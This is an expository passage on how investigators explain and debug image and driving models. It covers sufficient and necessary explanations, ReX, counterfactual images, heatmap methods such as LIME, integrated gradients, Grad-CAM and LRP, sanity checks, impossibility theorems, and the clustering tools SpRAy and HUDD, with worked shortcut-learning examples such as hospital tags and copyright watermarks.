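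A ranking can be weak because many obstacles tie. In the scene with obstacles 7, 8 and 9, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the crash, so all five have responsibility 1. In their paper on continuous inputs, Yaacov and colleagues therefore move obstacles instead of deleting them, and calculate responsibility as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that prevents the crash. Obstacle 8 then scores 0.90 (d ≈ 0.11), while obstacle 0 scores 0.36 (d ≈ 1.8). The three obstacles that suffice for the crash now have the three highest scores.

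With 10 to 14 obstacles in the same simulators, this ranking led to sufficient explanations in fewer runs than the ranking based on removal. The researchers also scored how early each ranking listed the obstacles in all of a scene's sufficient explanations, where a higher score is better. The new ranking raised the score from 0.10 to 0.45 in one LiteRacer setting, but both rankings scored 0.41 on MetaDrive's straight track with 10 obstacles.

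### Using an explanation to avoid the crash

A necessary explanation identifies which obstacles to change but not how far to move them. Yaacov and colleagues therefore also looked for counterfactual scenes, which are close to the original but do not produce the failure. Their method uses a third of its simulation runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, an earlier method that uses passing and failing runs to learn where safe scenes are likely to be.

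In LiteRacer, random search and the new method both succeeded every time, so these tracks give little evidence about which is more reliable. The difference was clearer in MetaDrive. With 200 runs per failure, the new method found a valid scene for 80 of the 100 failures on the straight track, compared with 44 for random search and 36 for DeCaF. On the curved track, the new method found 89, random search 80 and DeCaF 68. But on curved tracks with 18 obstacles and 300 runs, random search solved 18 of 20 failures and the new method solved 17.

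The new method usually changed the scene less than DeCaF or random search did. With 400 runs on a short, narrow, winding LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, its average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random search. DeCaF stayed closer to the original than the new method in only one setting. These averages cover only the failures that all three methods solved, which probably leaves out many of the hardest ones.

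All of these tests used stationary obstacles and a simulator in which the same scene always produces the same drive. They also kept the track's shape fixed, so the explanations could include obstacles but not bends in the road. A list of obstacles also can't identify a design fault, such as the Uber software discarding an object's earlier positions, although it may help investigators decide where to look.

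Investigators also have to reconstruct a real incident before they can alter it. Driving world models, which learn to predict what a car's cameras will see next, may eventually help. According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026), Waymo has demonstrated a simulation of a recorded drive along a different route. Investigators would still need evidence that the invented part of such a drive matches what would have happened on the road.

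### Covering parts of a single image

For an image classifier, the investigator can mask pixels, or cover them with a fixed value, instead of removing obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of pixels that produces the original label when all the others are masked. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding these explanations exactly is intractable and presents a tool called ReX that approximates them.

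ReX splits the image at random into four rectangles and runs the classifier on every combination of visible and masked rectangles. It gives each rectangle a responsibility based on the smallest sufficient combination that contains it, whereas the driving search uses necessary sets. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough by itself scores 1, and a part that needs four others scores 1/5. ReX then divides each responsible rectangle into four and repeats the tests until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one visible while dividing the other.

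Because the first split affects the result, ReX repeats the process from 20 random splits and averages the scores. It then starts with a fully masked image and uncovers pixels in order of score until the original label returns. The whole process takes about six seconds per image.

For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the explanations covered on average 3% to 4% of the image. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, they covered 14% to 22%. On one set of photographs, an average of 64% of the ResNet50 explanation lay inside the hand-drawn outline of the object. The rest could indicate a shortcut, but it could also be legitimate context or pixels that ReX uncovered unnecessarily.

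A single image often has several sufficient explanations. Chockler and colleagues found four in a picture of a starfish. In a picture of a bus, the rear tyre was enough for the label, and so was the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one. Suppose a model labels an X-ray "sick" if it contains either diseased lung tissue or the hospital tag. An investigator who stops at the first explanation may find only the lung tissue and conclude that the model works as intended. Running the model on the tag with everything else masked would reveal the shortcut.

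### When masking misleads

Masking can test the effect of something in the image, but not of something missing from it. The tag-reading model from the earlier example labels a sick patient "healthy" when the X-ray has no tag. It would also label a blank image "healthy", so the empty set of pixels is a sufficient explanation. The answer stays "healthy" whatever the investigator covers, so no set of pixels is a necessary explanation. To expose the shortcut, the investigator has to add a tag, which changes the answer to "sick".

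Masked images can also look unlike anything in the training data. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that virtually every masked image ReX creates is like this. ReX normally sets masked pixels to zero after preprocessing. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, the masked region becomes a flat, greyish patch. When the label changes, the investigator cannot be sure whether the cause was the loss of the covered content or the patch itself. Deleting an obstacle from a simulator avoids much of this problem because the result still looks like an ordinary track.

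Researchers disagree about what should replace the removed part of an image. *3D ReX* (2025) reviews studies that tried constant values, noise and blurring, as well as later work that judged these unsuitable for medical images and used generated content instead. However, another study found that masking brain scans with zeros gave explanations that agreed well with outlines drawn by people. This agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the explanations are faithful, because a faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut should disagree with such outlines.

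An investigator can check a result by filling the same region in several ways and by covering another region of the same size. If the label changes with only one kind of filling, that filling may have caused the change.

### Generating counterfactual images

Generative models can change a detail, or add one, without leaving a blank patch. A counterfactual image is a minimally edited version of an image on which the model's output changes. In general terms, the search starts from an image x and looks for an edited image x′ that minimises

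L(f(x′), y′) + λ d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and y′ is the output the investigator wants. L measures how far the model's output is from y′, d measures how much the image has changed, and λ sets their relative weight. If the search can change pixels freely, it often finds faint noise that alters the output but means nothing to a person. A generative model restricts the search to images that look realistic.

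*STEEX* (Jacob et al., 2022) applied this idea to portraits and driving scenes. A segmentation network first divides the picture into regions such as road, cars and sky. A second network describes the appearance of each region, and a generator redraws the picture from the regions and their descriptions. The search changes the descriptions until the driving model's decision changes, for example from "stop" to "go". The user can restrict the edits to chosen regions, perhaps to test whether changing the traffic light alone would change the decision.

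STEEX keeps the layout of the scene fixed, so it can change a car's colour but not its position. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents objects separately, so the search can also move them. An investigator can then ask whether a car would have stopped if a pedestrian had stood closer to the kerb. Zemni and colleagues report that, in a user study, the altered images were useful for anticipating failures and finding biases.

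Some newer methods start with a safe scene and look for a change that makes it dangerous. *CounterScene* (2026) identifies the road user whose behaviour keeps a scene safe and alters that user's path to create a conflict. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) edits hazards into driving images and compares the routes planning models choose before and after the edit. Some planners kept almost the same route and drove into the hazard. Others changed course considerably, but in the wrong direction or not by enough. So a changed output shows that the edit affected the model, but not that the model responded sensibly.

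Researchers also use counterfactual images to examine chest X-ray models and to retrain models that rely on shortcuts. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses ReX explanations to build counterfactual medical images.

### Edits that change too much

An edited image is useful evidence only if the investigator knows what the generator changed. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* states that existing methods often produce entangled changes, which hide why the model's output changed. Suppose a generator turns a red traffic light green and also brightens the road. If the driving model switches from "stop" to "go", either change could be responsible.

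The generator's own training data can cause this problem. If most X-rays with a hospital tag came from sick patients, a generator trained on them may add faint signs of disease whenever it adds a tag. The edit then changes both the shortcut and the intended feature, so it can't separate their effects.

The proposed remedy, VOCCE, represents an image as a set of "slots", each describing an object or part of one. It combines the slots with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. The search can then change only selected slots, which makes a targeted edit easier, although other parts of the picture may still change.

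An investigator can test for entangled changes with the same reasoning as in the driving scenes. The investigator can list the differences between the original and edited images, such as the green light and the brighter road, and undo them one at a time. If the model still answers "go" with the road's original brightness restored, but returns to "stop" when the light is red again, the light accounts for the changed answer. If either difference alone is enough to produce "go", undoing them one at a time will make both look irrelevant, so the investigator also has to undo them together.

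## Heatmaps: which pixels a prediction rests on

A heatmap is an image that shows how much each pixel or region contributed to one prediction, according to a score. ReX computes such scores as a step toward finding a sufficient explanation, but most heatmap methods produce only the scores and don't search for a smallest set of pixels. A bright patch over a hospital tag suggests that the model relied on the tag but doesn't prove it, because heatmap methods calculate scores in different ways and can give different results for the same prediction.

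### Four ways to calculate the scores

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs only the model's outputs, so it works with black-box access. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model that predicts the scores from the list of visible patches. The fit minimises

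Σ π(z) × (f(z) − w · z′)²

where the sum runs over the copies z. Here f(z) is the model's score for the label, z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one, and w contains one weight per patch. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) gives more influence to copies at a small distance D from the original image x, and σ sets how quickly that influence fades. LIME limits the number of patches with non-zero weights, for example to ten, so that a person can take in the result.

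Most of the computation goes into running the model on every copy. In 2016, explaining one prediction by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes. If the linear model predicts the scores of the masked copies poorly, its weights do not faithfully describe the network.

The other three methods need white-box access because they use the network's internal calculations. The simplest of these calculations is the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. It fails when the evidence for a label is already so strong that slightly more or less makes no difference. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the real image x:

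IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing gradients calculated at many small steps. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5% of the true integral, but describes the choice of baseline as an open question. The choice matters because a pixel with the same value as the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, the method cannot highlight the black parts of a tag.

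Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a coarse grid. This layer contains many feature maps, each recording where on the grid some learned pattern occurs. Let A^k_ij be the value of map k at grid position (i, j), let Z be the number of positions, and let y be the score for the label. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map and uses the averages as weights:

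a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

heatmap_ij = max(0, Σ_k a_k A^k_ij)

This takes one run of the network and part of one backward calculation, so it needs far less computation than integrated gradients. The drawback is low resolution. ResNet50 reduces a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a block 32 pixels wide, and a small tag can merge with its surroundings.

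Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule, neuron j receives

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) × R_k

where R_k is the share already given to neuron k in the layer above, and z_jk is the amount that neuron j contributed to neuron k's input. If neuron k received 0.5 from the lungs and 2 from the tag, the lungs get a fifth of its share and the tag gets four fifths. LRP takes one forward and one backward calculation, although each type of layer needs a suitable rule. Integrated gradients always gives identical heatmaps for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. LRP does not aim for this property, as *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) points out.

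### A shortcut worked out by hand

Suppose an X-ray model has only two inputs, l for signs of disease in the lungs and t for the hospital tag. Each is 0 when the cue is absent and 1 when it is present. The model's score for "sick" is

f(l, t) = min(1, 0.5l + 2t)

The tag alone gives the maximum score of 1, while diseased lungs alone give 0.5. If a sick patient's X-ray has a tag, then l = t = 1 and the score is also 1.

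The sum inside the formula is 2.5, far above the cap of 1, so a slight change to either input does not change the output. Both gradients are therefore 0, and a heatmap of them would be blank.

For integrated gradients, the baseline is an X-ray with neither cue. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the real image, both inputs equal α and the sum is 2.5α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.4. The gradients are 0.5 for the lungs and 2 for the tag up to that point, and 0 after it. The lungs therefore score 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the tag scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. These scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires.

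LIME would run the model on four copies. The score is 0 with both inputs masked, 0.5 with only the lungs visible, 1 with only the tag visible and 1 with both visible. If the four copies count equally and the linear model includes a constant, each weight is the average rise in the score when that input becomes visible. The lungs raise the score by 0.5 without the tag and by 0 with it, so their weight is 0.25. The tag raises the score by 1 without the lungs and by 0.5 with them, so its weight is 0.75. The linear model is off by 0.125 on all four copies because it cannot represent the cap.

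| Calculation | Lungs | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| LIME | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Fall in the score when that input is removed | 0 | 0.5 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. An investigator who reads "0.8" as the effect of removing the tag would be wrong, since the score would fall by only 0.5. The cap makes the effect of each input depend on the other, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that its method does not address such interactions.

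### The husky and the wolf

The best-known demonstration of a heatmap exposing a shortcut is from 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

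The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. The researchers then showed them the same photographs with LIME explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

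| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment was an easy test because both errors already suggested that the model relied on snow, and almost half of the students had thought of it without help. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may have come from a second look. Later user studies with planted shortcuts used stricter designs.

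Ribeiro and colleagues chose the snow in their wolf experiment themselves, to test an explanation method. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether people can read an explanation, not about how often networks learn shortcuts. People still often cite it as a natural case of shortcut learning. Delzer and Bender, for instance, list it next to the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag, which nobody had planted as a test.

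### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which part of an image affected the model, but not which property of that part. In the wolf experiment, a highlighted background could mean that the classifier responded to the snow's texture or to its brightness. If brightness was the cue, the classifier would also mistake a husky on pale sand for a wolf. An investigator can test this by changing one property at a time, for example by darkening the snow while keeping its texture.

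The same ambiguity can hide a shortcut when the heatmap highlights the expected region. Suppose most sick patients had their X-rays taken on a machine that produces higher contrast. A model could predict disease from the contrast inside the lungs, and the heatmap would highlight the lungs, as it would for a model that had learned to recognise the disease.

Some cues affect the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of present and absent patches can explain this, because every patch is sepia. Blur causes the same difficulty, as do the JPEG compression settings that Stojnić and colleagues used as an invisible shortcut. The heatmap may spread over the whole picture, or it may highlight the edges where blur is easiest to detect, which an investigator could mistake for a response to the object's outline. Sharpening or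 blurring the whole image would be a better test.

Like masking, a heatmap cannot show that a missing tag led the X-ray model to predict "healthy", because the image has no tag pixels to highlight.

### Randomisation tests

Even a heatmap that highlights a plausible object may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using the model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. An investigator judging such a heatmap by eye could mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

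Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests of heatmap methods. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second compares the trained network's heatmaps with those of another network trained on the same images with shuffled labels. Because the shuffled labels have no connection to what the images show, this other network has to memorise its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces much the same heatmap for the original network as for the randomised or shuffled-label one, the heatmap cannot help find a fault in what the original network learned.

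Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

When the researchers randomised the top layers, the pattern of positive and negative scores from integrated gradients lost almost all resemblance to the original, but the bird was still visible in the heatmap. This happens because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so a white digit on a black background stays visible whatever the weights are. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that the numerical measures and the visual impression disagreed in this way for some methods in these tests. An investigator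 repeating the test should therefore compare the signed scores as well as the pictures.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures came from the choice of images. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained one does. The two networks' heatmaps should then look alike, even if the method is faithful to both.

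To test this, they designed tasks in which the relevant part of the picture was known. In one task, some images contained a handwritten digit next to a rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while a second learned to identify the shape. In another task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient now both highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different heatmaps for the random ones.

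This reply weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but Yona and Greenfeld still accept the idea behind the tests, that a method for explaining a model should produce results that depend on that model. They examined only two methods and only the test with random weights, and judged the results from example images. Their larger concern is that the tests may be too easy to pass, since a heatmap can change whenever the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.

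Researchers still use the tests as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that a new image model's heatmaps changed greatly when its weights were randomized. This rules out the edge-detector problem for that model, but it doesn't show that the highlighted patches caused the predictions.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from some heatmap scores. The result covers methods that are both complete, as defined above, and linear. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method that averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other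 inputs.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the model responds when one input changes within a small range, such as the brightness of a tag. It makes two main assumptions:

- The input can vary throughout that range, and the baseline includes values somewhat outside it. A black baseline usually satisfies this for a pixel that isn't close to black.
- The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user might want to test within the range and follow simple straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough.

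Suppose the user has to decide from the scores alone whether the model ignores small changes in the tag or responds to them. Let specificity be the user's chance of being right about a model that ignores them, and sensitivity the chance of being right about a model that responds, each taken for the least favourable model of its kind. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the heatmap and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. Under these assumptions, using the scores is therefore not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

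Suppose, for example, that the only input is t, the brightness of a tag, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 0.5. Completeness then forces t's score to equal f(0.5) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(0.4) | f(0.5) | f(0.6) | Heatmap score | Responds to small changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2.5t) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2t | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
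| \|1 − 4t\| | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | Yes |

A score of 0 or 1 is possible whether the model ignores small changes or responds to them. The scores correctly describe the difference between the actual tag and a black one, but they don't show what happens between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem concerns worst cases, so it doesn't settle whether networks trained on real images behave this badly. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three standard datasets of small images, then used each heatmap method to predict whether brightening a pixel would raise the score and whether the model responds to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, though these two sometimes did much better on tables of data.

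The theorem is more relevant than these experiments to finding a hospital tag, because the proof extends to groups of inputs, while the experiments treated each pixel separately and sampled only ten at a time. A single pixel seldom affects a prediction much, but a tag covers many pixels that change together. A heatmap could therefore be useless for ranking individual pixels and still highlight the corner of an X-ray that contains the tag.

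Several cases escape the theorem. For a linear model, all the methods they consider recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change, the plain gradient gives the right answer, because that is what a gradient measures. The most useful exception for an investigator is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. If the model's output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n randomly chosen values of an input within a range δ reveal a response of size ε with a probability of at least

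1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs give about a 90% chance of detecting the response. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs can vary independently. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would give over a 90% chance. An investigator who only wants to know whether the label changes when the whole tag is removed needs far fewer runs, though the result can still depend on what fills the space.

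*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated cues can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete now means that the ranking puts every pair of cues in order. Suppose a hospital trains the same network twice and gets two equally accurate models, one relying more on the tag and the other more on the lungs. A single ranking for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two cues tied, which makes it incomplete. The result still allows a faithful explanation of one particular model, but an investigator who has lost the failed model cannot safely explain a retrained copy instead.

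### Heatmaps for models that do not name a class

All the formulas so far start from the score for a label. Many systems instead build on a model that learned without labels and turns each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Developers then train a small classifier on these representations. If the representations contain a shortcut, every classifier trained on them can rely on that shortcut.

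Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. In place of a class score, they explained why a model treats two images as similar. Let Φ_k(x) be the k-th number in the representation of image x. The similarity of images x and x′ is the sum of Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x′) over all k. Their method, BiLRP, calculates an ordinary LRP heatmap of each image for every k and combines them:

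BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means that the method multiplies every pixel's score in one image by every pixel's score in the other. The result shows which pairs of regions made the images similar. Because there are so many pairs, the researchers grouped the pixels into patches and drew lines between the patches that contributed most.

The researchers first examined PubMedCLIP, a medical model that learned to match images with captions. For pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients, the lines connected pieces of text printed on the images. The general-purpose model CLIP similarly matched two photographs of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. For photographs of fish, all three general-purpose models tested responded to the people instead of the fish, and CLIP responded mainly to the people's faces.

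The researchers then checked whether these cues affected accuracy. They trained classifiers on the representations and tested them on images where the cue no longer helped predict the label. For the trucks, they inserted the logo into every image. For the fish, they kept only photographs with people and rebalanced the classes.

| Task | Model | Accuracy on the original test | Accuracy on the changed test |
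|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| Trucks | SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Trucks | Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trucks | Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Fish | CLIP | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| Fish | SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Fish | Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Fish | Trained with labels | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is more convincing than the fish result because the researchers changed only the logo. The BiLRP maps had shown SimCLR and Barlow Twins responding to the truck itself, and those models lost almost no accuracy. When the researchers removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, its accuracy with the added logo rose to 85.0%. The fish test compares different photographs, and those with people may be harder to classify. Even the model trained with labels lost two points, so probably only part of Barlow Twins' 7.5-point loss comes from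 the shortcut.

For COVID-19, the training data combined a large collection of X-rays from patients without the disease with a smaller, more varied collection that included all the COVID-19 cases. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two labels, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on images from the varied collection. In that collection, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. There were only 25 such patients, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 60%. The classifier made no errors on images from the large collection, which fits the idea that it partly learned to recognise where an image came from.

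Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to explain a cue spread over the whole image. They studied D2Neighbors, a simple system that detects faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of faultless ones and raising an alarm if none is similar enough. An ordinary LRP heatmap mostly highlighted the real defects but also gave some weight to the empty background, without showing why.

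They therefore added a step that splits the image into patterns, from broad gradations to very fine detail, and then reassembles it. This leaves the prediction unchanged but lets LRP score each level of detail as well as each pixel. Much of the unexplained background score came from the finest detail, which has nothing to do with the defects.

This suggested that the system would fail without the fine detail, so the researchers shrank the photographs with a better method that smooths out such detail. The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated system, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. After the researchers added a blurring step at the input, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 on the smoothed photographs and PatchCore scored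 0.96.

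## Grouping many cases to find a common cause

A heatmap usually explains one prediction. If the heatmap for a misclassified X-ray highlights the hospital tag, the model may rely on tags routinely, or this tag may have mattered only because it covered part of a rib. An investigator has to compare many cases to find out which.

A simple comparison can miss the pattern. In the earlier example, the model that reads the tag is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients. Half of those 50 have a tag, as do half of all patients, so the investigator learns nothing from finding a tag on one failed X-ray. Comparing error rates across all patients doesn't help either, because the model is wrong 5% of the time with a tag and 5% of the time without one. The shortcut shows up only when the investigator compares error rates within each label. Among healthy patients, the model is wrong about all 25 with a tag and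 none of the 475 without one.

An investigator who already suspects the tag can make that comparison by hand. Otherwise, the investigator needs a method that groups cases before anyone knows what they have in common. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) point out in *SAFE* that carmakers have a similar need, because their safety analyses have to identify the kinds of situation in which a network tends to fail. Explaining failures one at a time doesn't do this.

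### Spectral relevance analysis

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts predictions by their heatmaps. If a model relied on the same corner of two very different photographs, the two heatmaps will look alike even though the photographs do not. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the procedure:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of one class, such as "horse".
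2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. The researchers used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the scores in each cell. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Connect each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is about the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the resulting graph to estimate how many separate groups it contains.
5. Assign the heatmaps to groups with a standard clustering algorithm, then look at the images in each group.

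For step 4, let W be a table with a 1 for each connected pair of heatmaps and a 0 for every other pair. Let D be a table with each heatmap's number of connections on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph's Laplacian is

L = D − W

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. Any v that is constant within each unconnected group gives Lv = 0, so L has as many eigenvalues equal to 0 as there are groups with no connections between them.

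Suppose three heatmaps highlight a horse and are all connected to one another, while two others highlight a copyright tag and are connected only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups.

Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak connection of strength 0.1 joins the horse group to the tag group, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08 and the third to about 2.05. The jump between them, known as an eigengap, still indicates two groups. With more overlap the jump disappears, and the eigenvalues no longer indicate the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L to compare classes with different numbers of images.

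### The horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs. They compared a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of many small patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier, with a neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The two models were almost equally good at recognising horses. Average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks the horse photographs above the others, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

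The heatmaps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four groups:

- a horse and its rider
- a copyright tag on an upright photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions
- a copyright tag on a wide photograph

The network's heatmaps formed a single connected group, and so did the photographs when the researchers clustered them without heatmaps. Sorting the photographs by appearance would therefore not have revealed the tag, which covers only a few pixels.

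About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same online collection and had the tag in the bottom left corner or elsewhere along the bottom edge. When the researchers edited the tag out of a photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it "horse". These edits show that the tag alone could change the classifier's answer, which the groups of heatmaps only suggested.

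The researchers had already found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps before they used SpRAy, although people often cite this case as SpRAy's discovery. The horse analysis therefore shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* describes tools that others can use to repeat the analysis.

### A shortcut in the padding

The aeroplane photographs are a better test of whether SpRAy can find an unknown shortcut, because the researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with how the network recognised aeroplanes. SpRAy then picked out a small group of aeroplane photographs whose heatmaps highlighted the top and bottom edges.

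The cause was the preprocessing. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers filled the space above and below each wide photograph by repeating its outermost pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually produced smooth blue bands.

To test the explanation, they made the photographs square by mirroring the image at its edges, cropping it, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All of these lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" compared with repeating the edge pixels. The network consistently used the padding as a cue, but a separate measurement found that most of its evidence for this class came from the aeroplane itself.

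The horse photographs also show how a group of cases can suggest the wrong cause. Both models recognised horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the hurdles, but the network's highlighted the horse and rider, who were shown from the front in mid-jump. An investigator who compared only the scores might have concluded that the network relied on hurdles too.

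### Grouping only the failures

SpRAy includes correct answers, which is useful for auditing a model that has not yet failed. After a failure, an investigator may prefer to start with the images the model got wrong, as HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs) does. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) describe HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. They developed it with IEE, a company that makes sensors for monitoring people in cars.

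HUDD uses LRP to score the neurons in the network's internal layers as well as the pixels. This lets it group images by patterns that the network has detected, which depend less on details such as the background. For images a and b, the distance within one layer is

d(a, b) = √( Σ_i (H_i(a) − H_i(b))² )

where H_i(a) is the rescaled score of neuron i for image a. Each failed image starts as its own group. HUDD then keeps merging the two groups whose combination adds least to the variation within groups. It chooses the number of groups at the point where splitting them further would bring little improvement, and it keeps the layer that produces the most tightly packed groups. An engineer looks at a few images from each.

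Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. Four monitor a driver's face and used simulated images, and the other two used real photographs.

| Task | Failed test images | Groups | Original accuracy | After retraining with HUDD | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
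| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Points on the face | 1,554 | 71 | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
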